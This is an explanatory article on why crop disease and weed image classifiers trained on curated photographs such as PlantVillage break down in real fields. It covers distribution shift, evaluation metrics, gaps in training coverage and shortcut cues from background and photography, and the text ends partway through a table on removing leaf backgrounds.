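# Why category boundaries learned from curated images break under natural biological variation: evidence from agricultural field trials

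## How an image classifier draws a category boundary, and how plants vary

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. In farming, its two main uses are naming the disease on a leaf, often from a grower's phone, and telling weeds from crop plants so that a machine can treat only the weeds. Developers have trained many classifiers on curated images, which are photographs selected or staged to show clear examples, such as a single leaf on plain paper. Since 2016, the best classifiers have labeled more than 99% of curated images correctly, but they do much worse in real fields.

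Researchers explain the gap in four ways. Some hold that the training photographs cover too little of the variation among living plants. Others suspect that the programs pick up traces of how the photographs were taken, such as the camera or the background. Others blame the categories, which may have no sharp visible edge, and still others blame the rule that turns a program's output into an action such as spraying. All four explanations concern the category boundary, which is the line, among all possible images, where a program switches from one label to another.

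### From photograph to label

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so the 32 by 32 pixel pictures that Maji (2026) uses in a university lecture come to 3,072 numbers each. A classifier is a formula that turns this list into a score for each label. Training sets the formula's adjustable constants, called parameters. The computer runs labelled photographs through the formula, compares the scores with the correct labels, and changes the parameters slightly to raise the correct labels' scores relative to the others. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a trained model.

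The best-known plant disease models came about in this way. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, worked with two neural networks, which are formulas built up in layers: AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, and GoogLeNet, with 5 million. Their better results came from versions that other researchers had already trained on photographs of everyday objects. They gave the last layer 38 outputs, one for each pairing of crop and disease (or crop and "healthy"), and let training adjust the whole network. A final step turns the 38 raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

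share of label k = exp(score k) / (exp(score 1) + ... + exp(score 38))

The model assigns each image the label with the largest share. Because the shares always add up to 1, every image gets one of the 38 labels, even a photograph of a boot or a leaf with a disease that is not on the list. The model thus divides all possible images into 38 regions with no gaps between them. Training determines the boundaries only near the training photographs. Farther away, their position is a by-product of the formula.

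The type of formula determines how flexible the regions are. Johnson (2022) points out in a lecture that the simplest type, the linear classifier, in effect has one template per label, and that the template for "horse" has two heads. A single template cannot adequately represent a label that has several distinct looks. Deep networks can bend a boundary around several looks, but only if the training photographs include them.

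### A crop and a weed in two measurements

Canola and wild mustard belong to the same plant family, and wild mustard is a weed. Syngenta's *Canola, Volunteer (Brassica campestris, Brassica napus)*, a company weed guide, separates the two by wild mustard's hairy stems and by the reddish-purple colour where its leaves join the stem. Suppose a model measures only these two features, each on a scale from 0 to 10. It gives the label "mustard" a score equal to hairs plus colour, and the label "canola" a fixed score of 8. The boundary is then the straight line on which hairs and colour add up to 8. With invented but plausible measurements, the formula for shares gives these results:

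| Plant | Hairs | Colour | Mustard score | Canola score | Share for canola | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult canola | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 99.75% | canola |
| Adult wild mustard | 8 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 0.25% | mustard |
| Canola seedling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 99.97% | canola |
| Wild mustard seedling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 99.97% | canola (wrong) |

The two measurements clearly separate adult wild mustard from adult canola, but they place seedlings of both species at the same point. A young seedling has only its seed leaves, or cotyledons, which were already present in the seed. The features that both measurements depend on appear later, on the true leaves. The Government of Ontario's *Mustard (Brassicaceae family)* describes wild mustard's first true leaves as hairy with wavy, toothed margins, while Sask Mustard's *How to distinguish mustard from canola* describes canola's as hairless on the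 upper surface.

The model is also more confident about the mustard seedling, which it misclassifies as canola, than about the adult canola, which it classifies correctly. Its confidence reflects how far an image lies from the boundary, and the seedling lies far out on the canola side, in a region with no training images.

A third measurement, seed-leaf shape, might separate wild mustard from canola. Wild mustard's seed leaves are kidney-shaped and canola's are heart-shaped, and a model could learn this difference from enough labelled seedlings. The difference is subtle even for people, though, and according to the Government of Manitoba's seedling guide, accurate identification is difficult until the first true leaf is visible. Manitoba growers readily identify barely emerged plants as redroot pigweed, but according to Manitoba Co-operator's *Early weed identification key for early management*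 (2018), such a plant may turn out to be waterhemp, which can resist the herbicide glyphosate.

Some pairs of species are rarely confused, even as seedlings. In *A Leaf-Level Dataset for Soybean-Cotton Detection and Segmentation* (2025), a model mistook soybean for cotton, or cotton for soybean, in fewer than 1% of early-stage cases. Its main difficulty with seedlings was finding the small leaves against the soil. How badly a boundary fails on young plants therefore depends on which species it separates.

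### How plants vary

Growers cannot wait for the true leaves. Fontaine, Foucher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taxonomical loss for weed seedlings image classification* that mechanical weeding works only on weeds with fewer than four leaves. The recommended stage for the herbicide imazethapyr is fewer than two leaves. Danish farmers often spray within 20 days of the crop's germination, according to *A Public Image Database for Benchmark of Plant Seedling Classification Algorithms* (2017). But Strand and Miller (1979) complained in *Weed Seedling Identification* that most manuals featured mature weeds with flowers and fruit, and Fontaine and colleagues find that seedlings are still scarce or absent in most image collections.

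Plants keep changing in appearance as they grow past the seedling stage. Horseweed spends part of its life as a rosette, a flat circle of leaves on the ground, and later sends up a flowering stem. *WeedNet* (Shen, Ayanlade and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and also describes common lambsquarters, whose leaves vary in shape and size with the nutrients and water in the soil. Two lambsquarters plants of the same age can therefore look different because one had a dry spring.

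Different species can look alike, even though plants within a single species vary widely. Shen and colleagues' model identifies 1,593 weed species with 91% accuracy. Its accuracy is about 5 percentage points higher when it names only the genus, the group of closely related species, so more than half of its errors are between species in the same genus, such as redroot pigweed and waterhemp. Seedlings can look alike even when they come from separate families. Michigan State University's *Early-identification and postemergence management of broadleaf weeds in vegetables* lists lambsquarters, pigweeds, smartweeds, purslane and nightshades, which belong to separate families, as plants that people often confuse when young.

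Breeding adds variation within a single crop label. "Canola" covers Polish and Argentine types, and Syngenta's guide describes the Polish type's leaves as wrinkled, yellow-green and spiny underneath. A model trained on images of only one type learns only part of the crop's variation.

Diseases also vary, above all in severity, and the same label covers everything from a few specks to a dead leaf. Temperature, soil moisture, humidity, wind and leaf wetness all affect severity (Hilal, Sofi and Goel, 2026, *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets*). They act on both the plant's susceptibility and the growth of the pathogen, the organism that causes the disease. The same disease can therefore produce a different range of symptoms in a wet year than in a dry one. Many diseases also show on the underside of the leaf or on other parts of the plant, where a photograph from above misses them.

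Leaves also suffer damage unrelated to disease. Insects chew holes, hail tears and bruises leaves, and herbicide drifting from a neighbouring field can yellow, bleach or curl them. Some of this damage looks like infection, and a model without a label for it must classify it as a disease or as "healthy". Mixed infections, where a leaf has two diseases at once, cause a related problem. If the shares must add up to 1, evidence for one disease lowers the other's share, and the model reports only the class with the largest share.

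### PlantVillage, the model case of curated images

The photographs behind the 99% figure come from PlantVillage, an online platform for crop health. In *An open access repository of images on plant health*, Hughes and Salathé (2015) released 54,309 images of leaves from 14 crops (later users count three or four fewer) and described how they were collected. Two technicians took most of the pictures at experimental research stations linked to American universities. They went to field trials in which the crop had one disease, picked leaves, and laid each on grey or black paper outdoors, in sun or under cloud. They took four to seven shots of each leaf with the same model of Sony compact camera, turning the leaf between shots. They then cropped out much of the background and rotated every picture so the leaf tip pointed up.

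Plant pathologists diagnosed the plants on the spot and had infected many of them themselves, which made the labels unusually reliable. Kelsee Baranowski of the PlantVillage team told Penn State that access to deliberately infected trials made it possible to collect enough images. But the procedure left out most of the variation that growers meet. By design, it excluded mixed infections, the rest of the plant, neighbouring plants and the soil. The labels give the crop and the disease, but not the severity, growth stage or variety.

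Five of the crops also have only one label each: every orange leaf has citrus greening, every squash leaf has powdery mildew, and every soybean, blueberry and raspberry leaf is healthy. These crops make up about a quarter of all the images, and a model can label them correctly by recognising the species, without detecting disease. It has no category for a healthy orange leaf. The backgrounds were not quite uniform either. *Meta-Album* (2023), a collection that reuses the photographs, left out corn common rust, the only label with a black background.

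### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians use the term distribution shift for any difference between the images used to train a model and the images it later classifies. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes three kinds. Here, x is an image, y is its label, and P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the image.

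In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Potato late blight on grey paper and late blight deep in a wet canopy look very different in photographs, but an expert would give both the same name. One standard correction gives extra weight in training to the photographs that most resemble the new setting. This can't correct for seedlings in the new setting if the training set contains none.

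Label shift is a change in the mix of labels, P(y), while the appearance of each class stays the same. PlantVillage has 2,000 pictures of diseased potato leaves and 152 of healthy ones, odds of about 13 to 1. A model trained on these pictures might give a leaf a 90% share for disease in a field where only one leaf in 20 is diseased. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the usual correction, which uses Bayes' theorem to replace the old mix with the new one. If the model's shares are accurate probabilities for the old mix, the correction divides the leaf's 9-to-1 odds of disease by about 250, which lowers the 90% to about 3.5%.

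Concept shift changes the meaning of the label, and therefore P(y | x). A canola plant in a canola field is the crop. If one comes up among wheat the next year, from seed left behind by the harvest, farmers call it a volunteer and treat it as a weed. No feature of the leaf distinguishes the two, so a model given only an image of the leaf cannot determine which label applies. Dive into Deep Learning describes this kind of shift as much harder to fix in a principled way, with little alternative in extreme cases to collecting new labels and retraining.

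A new season or region can bring more than one kind of shift at once. A wet spring, for example, can change both how the leaves look and what share of them are diseased. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania treat change over time and change of environment as largely separate from the three kinds of shift.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, flatters a model when one label is rare. Take a strip of field with 1,000 plants, of which 100 are weeds, and a model that flags 120 plants as weeds:

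| | Really a weed | Really a crop plant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it as a weed | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model passes it as crop | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The accuracy is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. A model that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are right, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 73% here. It is high only when both are high. Raising the score required to open a sprayer's nozzle usually increases precision and reduces recall.

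Researchers use mean average precision, or mAP, to evaluate models that also draw a box around each plant in a wider picture. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps enough with one a person drew. Gradually lowering the confidence score required for a detection produces a curve of precision against recall. The area under this curve is the average precision for one label, and mAP is the mean over all labels. A strict version also averages over several required overlaps, from 50% to 95%.

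*Multi-growth stage plant recognition* (2023), a study of the weed Palmer amaranth in cotton, reports a best strict mAP of about 27% for seedlings, the lowest of any growth stage. The model confused them with small grass weeds. Seedlings also had the smallest boxes, averaging 3.4 square centimetres, and slightly misplacing such a small box greatly reduces the overlap, so an mAP of 27% does not mean that the model misnamed 73% of the seedlings.

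### Why a random split tests less than an unseen field

All these measures depend on which images the tester holds back. In the usual method, a random split, the tester shuffles one collection, trains the classifier on 80% of it and tests on the remaining 20%. PlantVillage has four to seven shots of each leaf, so shuffling the images individually would put near-copies of the training pictures into the test. To prevent this, Mohanty and colleagues kept all shots of a leaf on the same side of the split when they knew which shots belonged together, as they did for 41,112 of their 54,306 images.

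Even when no leaf appears in both the training and test sets, the two sets have much in common. The test leaves come from the same research stations as the training leaves, often from the same infected plots, and were photographed on the same kind of paper with the same kind of camera. When Mohanty and colleagues trained on only 20% of the images and tested on the other 80%, accuracy was still 98.2%. They interpreted this as evidence that the model had not merely memorised its training pictures, but the same result would also be expected if the images were so uniform that a fifth of them represented the rest. The drop in accuracy from 99% to 31% on images from other sources is consistent with that explanation.

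An unseen field, meaning one that supplied no training images, differs from the training data in soil, weather, crop variety, local weeds, growth stage and perhaps camera, all at once. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, says the most critical step is to collect a separate set of images that matches the intended use and report performance on it. One unseen field is still a small sample, because even a thousand photographs from it share the same soil and one season's weather. The number of fields and seasons in a test therefore matters more than the number of photographs.

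## The view that training images cover too little of the variation

The simplest explanation of the gap is that the training photographs leave out most of the variation found in a field. Training determines a boundary only where there are photographs. Suppose a model learns potato late blight from spotless leaves and from leaves with large brown patches. A boundary that requires a large patch and one that requires only a small spot both sort these photographs perfectly, but they give opposite labels to a leaf in its first days of infection. A better network might happen to learn the right boundary, but only photographs of early infection can rule out the wrong one. The same problem arises with every variety, season or kind of damage that the collection lacks.

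If this argument is right, adding images of the missing plants to the training set should restore accuracy. A model trained on a small, varied collection should also classify new images more accurately than one trained on a large, uniform collection.

### The forecast of 2016

After training 60 models on PlantVillage, Mohanty and colleagues hoped that more varied images would improve the results. They had combined two networks, two starting points (from scratch, or with earlier training on everyday photographs), three versions of the images (colour, greyscale, and leaves cut out from their background) and five ways of dividing the images between training and testing. They used the greyscale and cut-out versions to check whether the networks were learning the lighting and background instead of the disease.

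Accuracy on held-out images ranged from 85.53%, for AlexNet trained from scratch on a fifth of the greyscale images, to 99.35%, for a pre-trained GoogLeNet fine-tuned on 80% of the colour images. Random guessing would score 2.63%. Removing the background lowered the best model's accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The team then collected photographs from other sources, using Bing and IPM Images, an archive of pest and disease photographs. After checking the results by eye, they had one set of 121 images and another of 119. Accuracy fell to 31.40% on the first set and 31.69% on the second. With so few images, sampling error alone means the true accuracy on the first set could be anywhere from about 23% to 40%. Both figures are also slightly inflated, because each comes from whichever model did best on that set. This was not a field trial either. The pictures came from sources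 such as university advisory services, which tend to publish clear examples, so growers' own photographs could well be harder to classify.

The models still did better than chance. The correct label was among the five highest-scoring ones for 52.89% of the first set and 65.61% of the second, compared with about 13% for five random picks. Accuracy also rose when the researchers specified the crop, as any grower could. For crops with at least two possible labels, it reached 47.8% on the first set and 54.5% on the second. For crops with at least three, it was 41.1% and 48.5%.

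These gains are smaller than they look, because knowing the crop also makes guessing easier. Random guesses would score 22.5% and 31.4% in the two-label case. The original model was right twelve times as often as chance, but only about twice as often when the crop was given. Much of its apparent skill on outside images therefore came from recognising the plant, and less from recognising what was wrong with it.

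Mohanty and colleagues concluded that "more (and more variable) data alone will be sufficient" to raise accuracy substantially, and reported that they were already collecting it. They wanted photographs of diseases on the living plant, taken from many angles and in settings as realistic as possible.

The experiment did little to test this forecast, because all 60 models learned from the same collection and the number of training images varied much more than their variety. The test on outside images showed that the training images lacked something, but it did not identify what. Noyan later argued that the models had relied on traces of how the pictures were taken.

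### Training on field images

Ten years later, researchers could test the forecast with images that others had collected since. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) merged six public collections from the United States, India, Ghana, Uganda and Tanzania into a set of 167,427 images of 18 crops, with 56 labels for crop and disease. The six include PlantVillage and PlantDoc. PlantDoc has 2,569 pictures with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light, and Hilal and colleagues class it as a mixture of laboratory and field images.

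The team trained the same small network on different collections and computed an F1 score for each label, then averaged the scores so that rare diseases counted as much as common ones:

| Training images | F1 on PlantVillage | F1 on PlantDoc |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 98.91% | 11.46% |
| PlantDoc | 31.87% | 57.37% |
| All six collections | 96.60% | 37.93% |

The PlantVillage model lost 87 points on PlantDoc. It rarely identified even the crop correctly, with an F1 score of 23.29% on that task. The PlantDoc model did much better when tested on PlantVillage, although PlantVillage has 21 times as many images as PlantDoc. As the coverage view predicts, the small, varied collection prepared the network for unfamiliar images better than the large, uniform one. But part of the difference may arise because a single leaf on plain paper is easier to classify than a leaf among many others, so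 any model might do better on PlantVillage than on PlantDoc, whatever its training images.

The bottom row is harder to interpret because the pooled training set included PlantDoc's own training images, so PlantDoc was not an unseen source for this model. Nalwanga and colleagues present the rise from 11.46% to 37.93% on PlantDoc as a partial recovery due to more diverse data, but a network trained on PlantDoc's training images alone reached 57.37%. Adding more than 100,000 photographs from elsewhere thus lowered the score by about 19 points.

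One plausible reason is that PlantDoc makes up only 1.5% of the pool, so the other collections largely determined where the boundaries fell. The pooled model also had more labels to choose from. The variety in the other collections did not make up for having few images like those in the test.

The team also tried a different design, in which the model first identifies the crop and then chooses among that crop's diseases. With pooled training, this design added 1.7 to 4.9 points on each of the six test sets, with the smallest gain on PlantDoc. The authors infer that coverage and diversity currently limit progress more than model design does. Their figures show that this redesign helped little, but they are weaker evidence that pooling solves the problem.

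### Grape, apple and carrot in the field

*A Smart Camera With Integrated Deep Learning Processing for Disease Detection* (Polder, Blok and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European project OPTIMA tested a camera system on working farms. The researchers mounted the camera on a trolley that a tractor could pull. In 2021 they ran the system in an Italian vineyard with downy mildew, a Spanish apple orchard with scab and a French carrot field with Alternaria leaf blight. The model draws a box around each leaf that it classifies as diseased.

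They first trained it on images of symptoms from 2019 and 2020, recorded in more controlled conditions and with other cameras, including phones. Then they continued the training on pictures from the 2021 campaign and tested both versions on the same held-out field images:

| Crop and disease | Diseased leaves in the test | Before field training | After field training | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
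| Grape, downy mildew | 105 | 47 found, 118 false alarms | 61 found, 18 false alarms | 34.8% | 66.3% |
| Apple, scab | 134 | 6 found, 78 false alarms | 60 found, 72 false alarms | 5.5% | 45.1% |
| Carrot, Alternaria | 178 | 9 found, 238 false alarms | 67 found, 73 false alarms | 4.2% | 42.1% |

In the vineyard, the first version already found almost half of the infected leaves, and field training helped mainly by removing 100 false alarms. In the orchard and the carrot field, the first version found almost nothing. Polder and colleagues attribute the carrot result to tiny, subtle lesions that the model could not detect until it had trained on similar ones.

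The best example of a gap in coverage comes from the apple orchard. The grower had sprayed the trees with copper sulphate to stop the scab from spreading. The spray left a shiny coating on the leaves that reflected the sun. Nobody had used copper sulphate in the earlier years, so the training set contained no coated leaves. Someone listing conditions to photograph could easily have missed this one.

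Besides copper, the authors blame leaves that hid one another and changes in light and blur from the moving trolley. The camera's angle and distance had also changed, so the trial cannot separate the effects of variation among plants from those of variation in photography. The retraining images came from the same campaign as the test images, so the higher scores are weak evidence of how the model would perform in another orchard or another year.

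Even when trained on field images from the same campaign, the model missed 42% of the diseased grape leaves and more than half of the diseased apple and carrot leaves. Gaps in the training images explain much of the initial failure, but including images from the right field does not guarantee a good detector.

### How many photographs would be enough?

The cure runs into arithmetic. Take a single label, such as apple scab, and suppose that its appearance depends on five factors, with invented but modest numbers of values for each:

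6 growth stages × 10 varieties × 4 kinds of season × 6 kinds of damage × 5 kinds of light = 7,200 combinations

The six damage categories might be none, insects, hail, herbicide, drought and a second disease. Grading the scab by four severity levels would raise the total to 28,800.

*SAGE* (2026) presents the largest collection of plant disease images with symptom descriptions to date. It contains 838,936 images for 1,251 diseases across 335 crops, an average of 671 per disease. If every image showed a different combination, they would cover an average of 9% of the 7,200 combinations for each disease. The real share must be lower, because the collection draws on earlier ones, among them PlantVillage and a set of altered copies of PlantVillage pictures.

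Images from real fields are even scarcer. In the review by Hilal and colleagues, the three public field collections that span several crops have 16,621 images in total, less than a third as many as PlantVillage. The largest field collection in their table, with 220,592 images, is private. Field images are also slow to collect. A soybean set of 9,648 images from Alabama took two years. A sugar beet set that does grade severity has only 20 images of mild disease.

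*AgriPath* (2026) adds that public collections rarely cover the same diseases in both the laboratory and the field, which makes it hard to tell which differences matter.

The count partly overstates the problem, because some combinations never occur and a few common ones may account for most of the leaves that growers photograph. A collection could miss most of the 7,200 combinations and still be useful. But the leaves in one orchard share their variety, their season and often their spray, so a gap in the collection can cause errors on nearly every leaf on one farm, rather than on a few leaves at each of many farms. This happened with the copper coating in Spain.

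### Learning the factors separately

The usual reply is that a model does not need training images of every combination. People who know what rust and seedlings look like can often recognise a rusted seedling the first time they see one. *Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Plant Disease Classification* (2020) starts from the premise that nobody can collect images of every disease on every crop in every environment. The study therefore merged PlantVillage's 38 labels into 20 diseases and one healthy class, regardless of crop. It then removed all pepper leaves from the training images to test whether a model could recognise disease on a crop absent from its training.

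The saving could be enormous. The five factors in the count have 7,200 combinations but only 6 + 10 + 4 + 6 + 5 = 31 separate values. Whether a model can exploit this depends on how it represents an image internally, as a long list of numbers computed from the pixels. Suppose that each factor always adds its own fixed contribution to the list. The representation of a plant that is missing from the training set then follows from three that are present:

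rusted seedling = rusted adult + healthy seedling − healthy adult

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, proved a general version of this for two factors. If the contributions add up in this way and are sufficiently independent, a training set needs to include each value in only two combinations. With ten values for each factor, a model trained on 20 of the 100 combinations could classify the other 80 perfectly.

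Getting a network to represent images this way is difficult. Uselis and colleagues trained networks on simple pictures, such as coloured digits and shapes, and withheld some combinations of factors. In one test, each factor had three values, and the training set showed each value in two combinations. The networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had trained on, but their accuracy for digits fell by about 78% on the withheld ones. With four times as many pictures of the same training combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80%.

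Training on more combinations helped. Once the training set included over three quarters of them, the internal contributions were close to additive, and accuracy on the rest passed 90% for most of the image sets. These results support the demand for more varied images rather than just more images. They also weaken the reply, because learning the factors separately was supposed to make most of the combinations unnecessary, and the networks did so only after training on most of them. Large models pretrained on other images did better than networks trained from scratch, but they too improved as the combinations became more varied.

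A study of leaf disease provides a partial test of this view. In *Cross-crop generalization in multi-species leaf disease recognition*, Cai, Farhana and colleagues (2026) trained a network on tomato, grape and apple leaves. They then froze all but the last layer and fitted a new last layer to 7,315 maize images and 7,588 potato images, reaching 88.99% accuracy on other maize images and 95.23% on other potato images. The network appeared to have learned features of disease that carry over between crops.

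For maize, however, the result was no better than a strong network trained only on everyday photographs achieved. Potato exceeded that baseline, but it belongs to the same plant family as tomato. The new layer had also trained on thousands of diseased leaves from each new crop, so the test combinations were not wholly unfamiliar. All the photographs were taken under controlled conditions, and when Cai and colleagues added strong artificial noise, accuracy fell to 76.10% for maize and 71.40% for potato. They conclude that the transfer is not robust to field conditions.

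Some factors also change each other's effects. The glare in the Spanish orchard appeared only when direct sun hit copper-coated leaves. Photographs of coated leaves under cloud and of bare leaves in sunshine would have covered both factors without showing the glare. To handle combinations like this, a developer would need either photographs of them or a model that had learned from other examples how coatings reflect light.

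## The view that models learn how the pictures were taken

Adding photographs of copper-coated leaves or early infections improves a model only if it was learning about leaves in the first place, and some researchers doubt that it was. Training rewards any cue that correlates with the label, so the shade of the background paper or the focus of the camera can serve as well as a lesion. A cue that predicts the label in the training images but has nothing to do with the disease is called a shortcut. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) cites a case from medicine in which networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital had taken a chest X-ray. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the hospital influenced the networks' predictions of pneumonia.

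On this view, the model learned a boundary between photo sessions, which happened to coincide with the diseases. When it fails on a new variety or a crop damaged by hail, the cause is the new photographs rather than the change in the plants. The boundary was flawed from the start, but the usual test doesn't reveal this because held-out images from the same sessions contain the same shortcut.

Models trained on PlantVillage could learn how the pictures were taken. Its technicians photographed one disease per trial, so the images with a given label may come from only a few days and places.

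### Eight pixels of background

Noyan looked for a shortcut in PlantVillage by keeping only eight pixels from each 256-by-256-pixel image, at the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. These pixels show none of the plant unless a leaf reaches the edge of the frame. They make up less than 0.1% of the background, and keeping only them reduces each image from 196,608 numbers to 24.

Noyan then trained a random forest with default settings on 80% of the reduced images and tested it on the other 20%. A random forest combines the results of many chains of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the top left corner darker than this?" It classified 49.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among the 38 labels.

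As a control, Noyan ran the same test on a well-known collection of handwritten digits. Each digit sits in the middle of a uniform background, so the eight pixels should contain no information about the digit. The forest scored 11.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the method does not produce high scores by itself.

The 2.6% baseline for the 49.0% result assumes that all labels are equally common. But about 5,500 of PlantVillage's images show citrus greening on orange, so a program that always gave this answer would be right about 10% of the time. The way Noyan split the images could matter more. The split was random and apparently didn't keep all shots of a leaf together, so the random forest could sometimes match a test image to another shot of the same leaf. Its accuracy might be lower than 49.0% on new leaves from the same sessions.

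The test also shows only that the cue exists, and a network that sees the whole leaf may make little use of it. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four networks on whole images and then tested them on small patches, mostly of background, enlarged to full size. On a version of PlantVillage with 15 labels, the networks averaged 12.9% accuracy, against 6.7% for guessing. That is a much weaker effect than Noyan's, but enlarged patches are so unlike the whole images used in training that this test may miss some of what the networks use.

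Field photographs can contain shortcuts too. In OpenSprayer, a set of weed images taken from a spraying platform, networks given only the patches reached 70.2% accuracy with two labels. Accuracy stayed well above chance when the team made the labels equally common, though some patches may have included part of a weed. In DeepWeeds, another field collection, accuracy was about chance with balanced labels. It had been 51.7% before balancing, against 11.1% for guessing, apparently because the networks gave most patches one of the common labels.

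### Why cutting out the leaf is not enough

Noyan argues that removing the paper background behind a leaf does not remove all signs of how the picture was taken, because light, focus and camera settings affect every pixel, including those of the leaf. Mohanty and colleagues removed the backgrounds in 2016 and lost almost no accuracy. This seemed to show that their model relied on the leaf, but by Noyan's argument it could still have relied on differences in how the pictures were taken.

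To test this, Noyan reduced each image to a single number, its blur, which should be similar for all labels. A random forest trained only on the blur of the whole image scored 11.7%. The score was 10.0% with the blur of the cut-out leaf and 10.8% with that of the background. Removing the background therefore left most of the cue in place.

The argument is sound, but these numbers support it only weakly. They are close to the 10% accuracy that a program would get by always answering "citrus greening". Measures of blur also depend on the subject of a photograph. A leaf covered in small spots has more fine detail than a smooth one, so some of the 10.0% could come from the plant rather than from how the picture was taken.

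### A shortcut in numbers

An invented example shows why training favours a shortcut over the real sign of a disease. Suppose half of the training leaves are diseased, and technicians photographed 95% of the diseased leaves on dark paper and 95% of the healthy ones on pale paper. The real sign, a brown spot, is less reliable. It appears on only 80% of diseased leaves, because some infections are recent, and 20% of healthy leaves have a similar mark from insects or hail.

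If the two cues are otherwise unrelated, the best model for these images multiplies their odds. Dark paper counts 19 to 1 in favour of disease, and a spot counts 4 to 1. In the field, the background is dark half the time, whether or not the leaf is diseased, so it agrees with the label in only 50% of cases. For every 100 diseased leaves, the model gives these results:

| Background | Spot | Leaves in training | Leaves in the field | Share for "diseased" | Label |
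|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | yes | 76 | 40 | 98.7% | diseased |
| Dark | no | 19 | 10 | 82.6% | diseased |
| Pale | yes | 4 | 40 | 17.4% | healthy (wrong) |
| Pale | no | 1 | 10 | 1.3% | healthy (wrong) |

The figures for healthy leaves mirror these. The model is right 95% of the time in training but 50% of the time in the field, which is no better than chance. Ignoring the background would make it right 80% of the time in both places, but training favors using the background because that gives 95% in training. The spot changes the model's confidence but never its answer. The model's confidence still averages about 91% in the field, so a user couldn't tell from it that half of the answers are wrong.

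Noyan argues that if bias in the collection caused the drop on outside images, collecting more data will not help. The example suggests that this is true only of more images of the same kind. If a third of the training images came from the field, the background would agree with the label in only 80% of cases, no more often than the spot does. With a larger share of field images, the model would rely on the spot. Varied images can therefore correct a shortcut as well as fill a gap in coverage, provided that each label gets its share of them.

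### When only some labels come from the field

Ferentinos (2018) extended PlantVillage from 38 to 58 labels, partly with field photographs, and reported 99.53% accuracy. According to Noyan's count, 28 labels (48%) had only laboratory images, 18 (31%) had only field images, and 12 (21%) had both. A model that can distinguish field from laboratory images can therefore rule out 28 labels for every field photograph and 18 for every laboratory one.

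The setting alone would rarely identify the label, since 30 or 40 labels remain possible. It would if, for example, all the healthy leaves of a crop were photographed in the laboratory and all the diseased ones in the field. Noyan inferred the problem from the published description because the images are not public, and could not measure how much the model relied on the setting. Saikawa, Cap and colleagues (2019), in *AOP*, note that the success rate on the 58 labels fell from 99.5% to about 33% when the model was trained only on laboratory images and tested on field images. Either a shortcut or poor coverage could cause this drop.

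### What attention maps can show

Researchers often look for shortcuts using attention maps, which colour an image according to how much each region contributed to the answer. A common method, Grad-CAM, calculates how strongly the score for the chosen label depends on values in a late layer of the network, where each value still corresponds to a region of the image.

In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) used Grad-CAM to explain why their network failed on field images. They built a network of 193,190 parameters, small enough for a cheap phone, and trained it on PlantVillage. Its accuracy was 98.88% on held-out PlantVillage images but 13.10% on 252 images from PlantDoc. The accuracy of two larger networks, pretrained on everyday photographs, fell from above 99% to 28.57% and 26.98%.

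In every PlantDoc image that Ho-Lam and Nguyen display, more than 80% of the model's attention lay outside the leaf. This was true even when the model correctly called the leaf healthy, so it may have relied mostly on something other than the leaf. Ho-Lam and Nguyen conclude that the models had partly learned to recognise how the photos were taken.

The maps are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. Ho-Lam and Nguyen give no baseline, and if a leaf fills a fifth of the picture, attention spread evenly over the image would also put 80% outside the leaf. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a model that detects no familiar features on a leaf may respond to the background as a result. Ho-Lam and Nguyen treat the measure as qualitative, and they trained each network only once.

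In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training images so that they knew what each model relied on. Attention maps and two other kinds of explanation did not reliably reveal a shortcut to users who didn't already know what to look for. They did especially badly with cues that people can't easily see, such as a blurred background. Attention maps also sometimes pointed to shortcuts that a model did not use.

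Even a saliency map centred on the leaf proves little, because the lighting and focus of the photo session also affect how the leaf looks. Maps are most useful for suggesting what to test next. The test has to change only the suspected cue and measure how the model's answers differ.

### What remains after removing the background

Several teams have tested how removing the background from leaf images affects a model's performance on images from other sources. Saikawa and colleagues trained a network on images of cucumber leaves from one farm and tested it on images from other farms, with and without a program that cut out the leaf and corrected the brightness. Shibuya (2022), in *Evaluation and Investigation of an Automatic Plant Disease Diagnosis System*, repeated the comparison with a version of the same program on 221,842 images of four crops from across Japan. Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset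 Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, blacked out everything except the leaf in three collections of rice images, then trained a model on one collection and tested it on another.

| Study and crop | Measure | Same source | New source | New source, background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saikawa and colleagues, cucumber | accuracy | 97.5% | 40.3% | 52.5% |
| Shibuya, tomato | F1 | 99.0% | 65.2% | 66.4% |
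| Shibuya, strawberry | F1 | 99.5% | 87.6% | 85.0% |
| Shibuya, cucumber | F1 | 98.2% | 45.3% | 48.1% |
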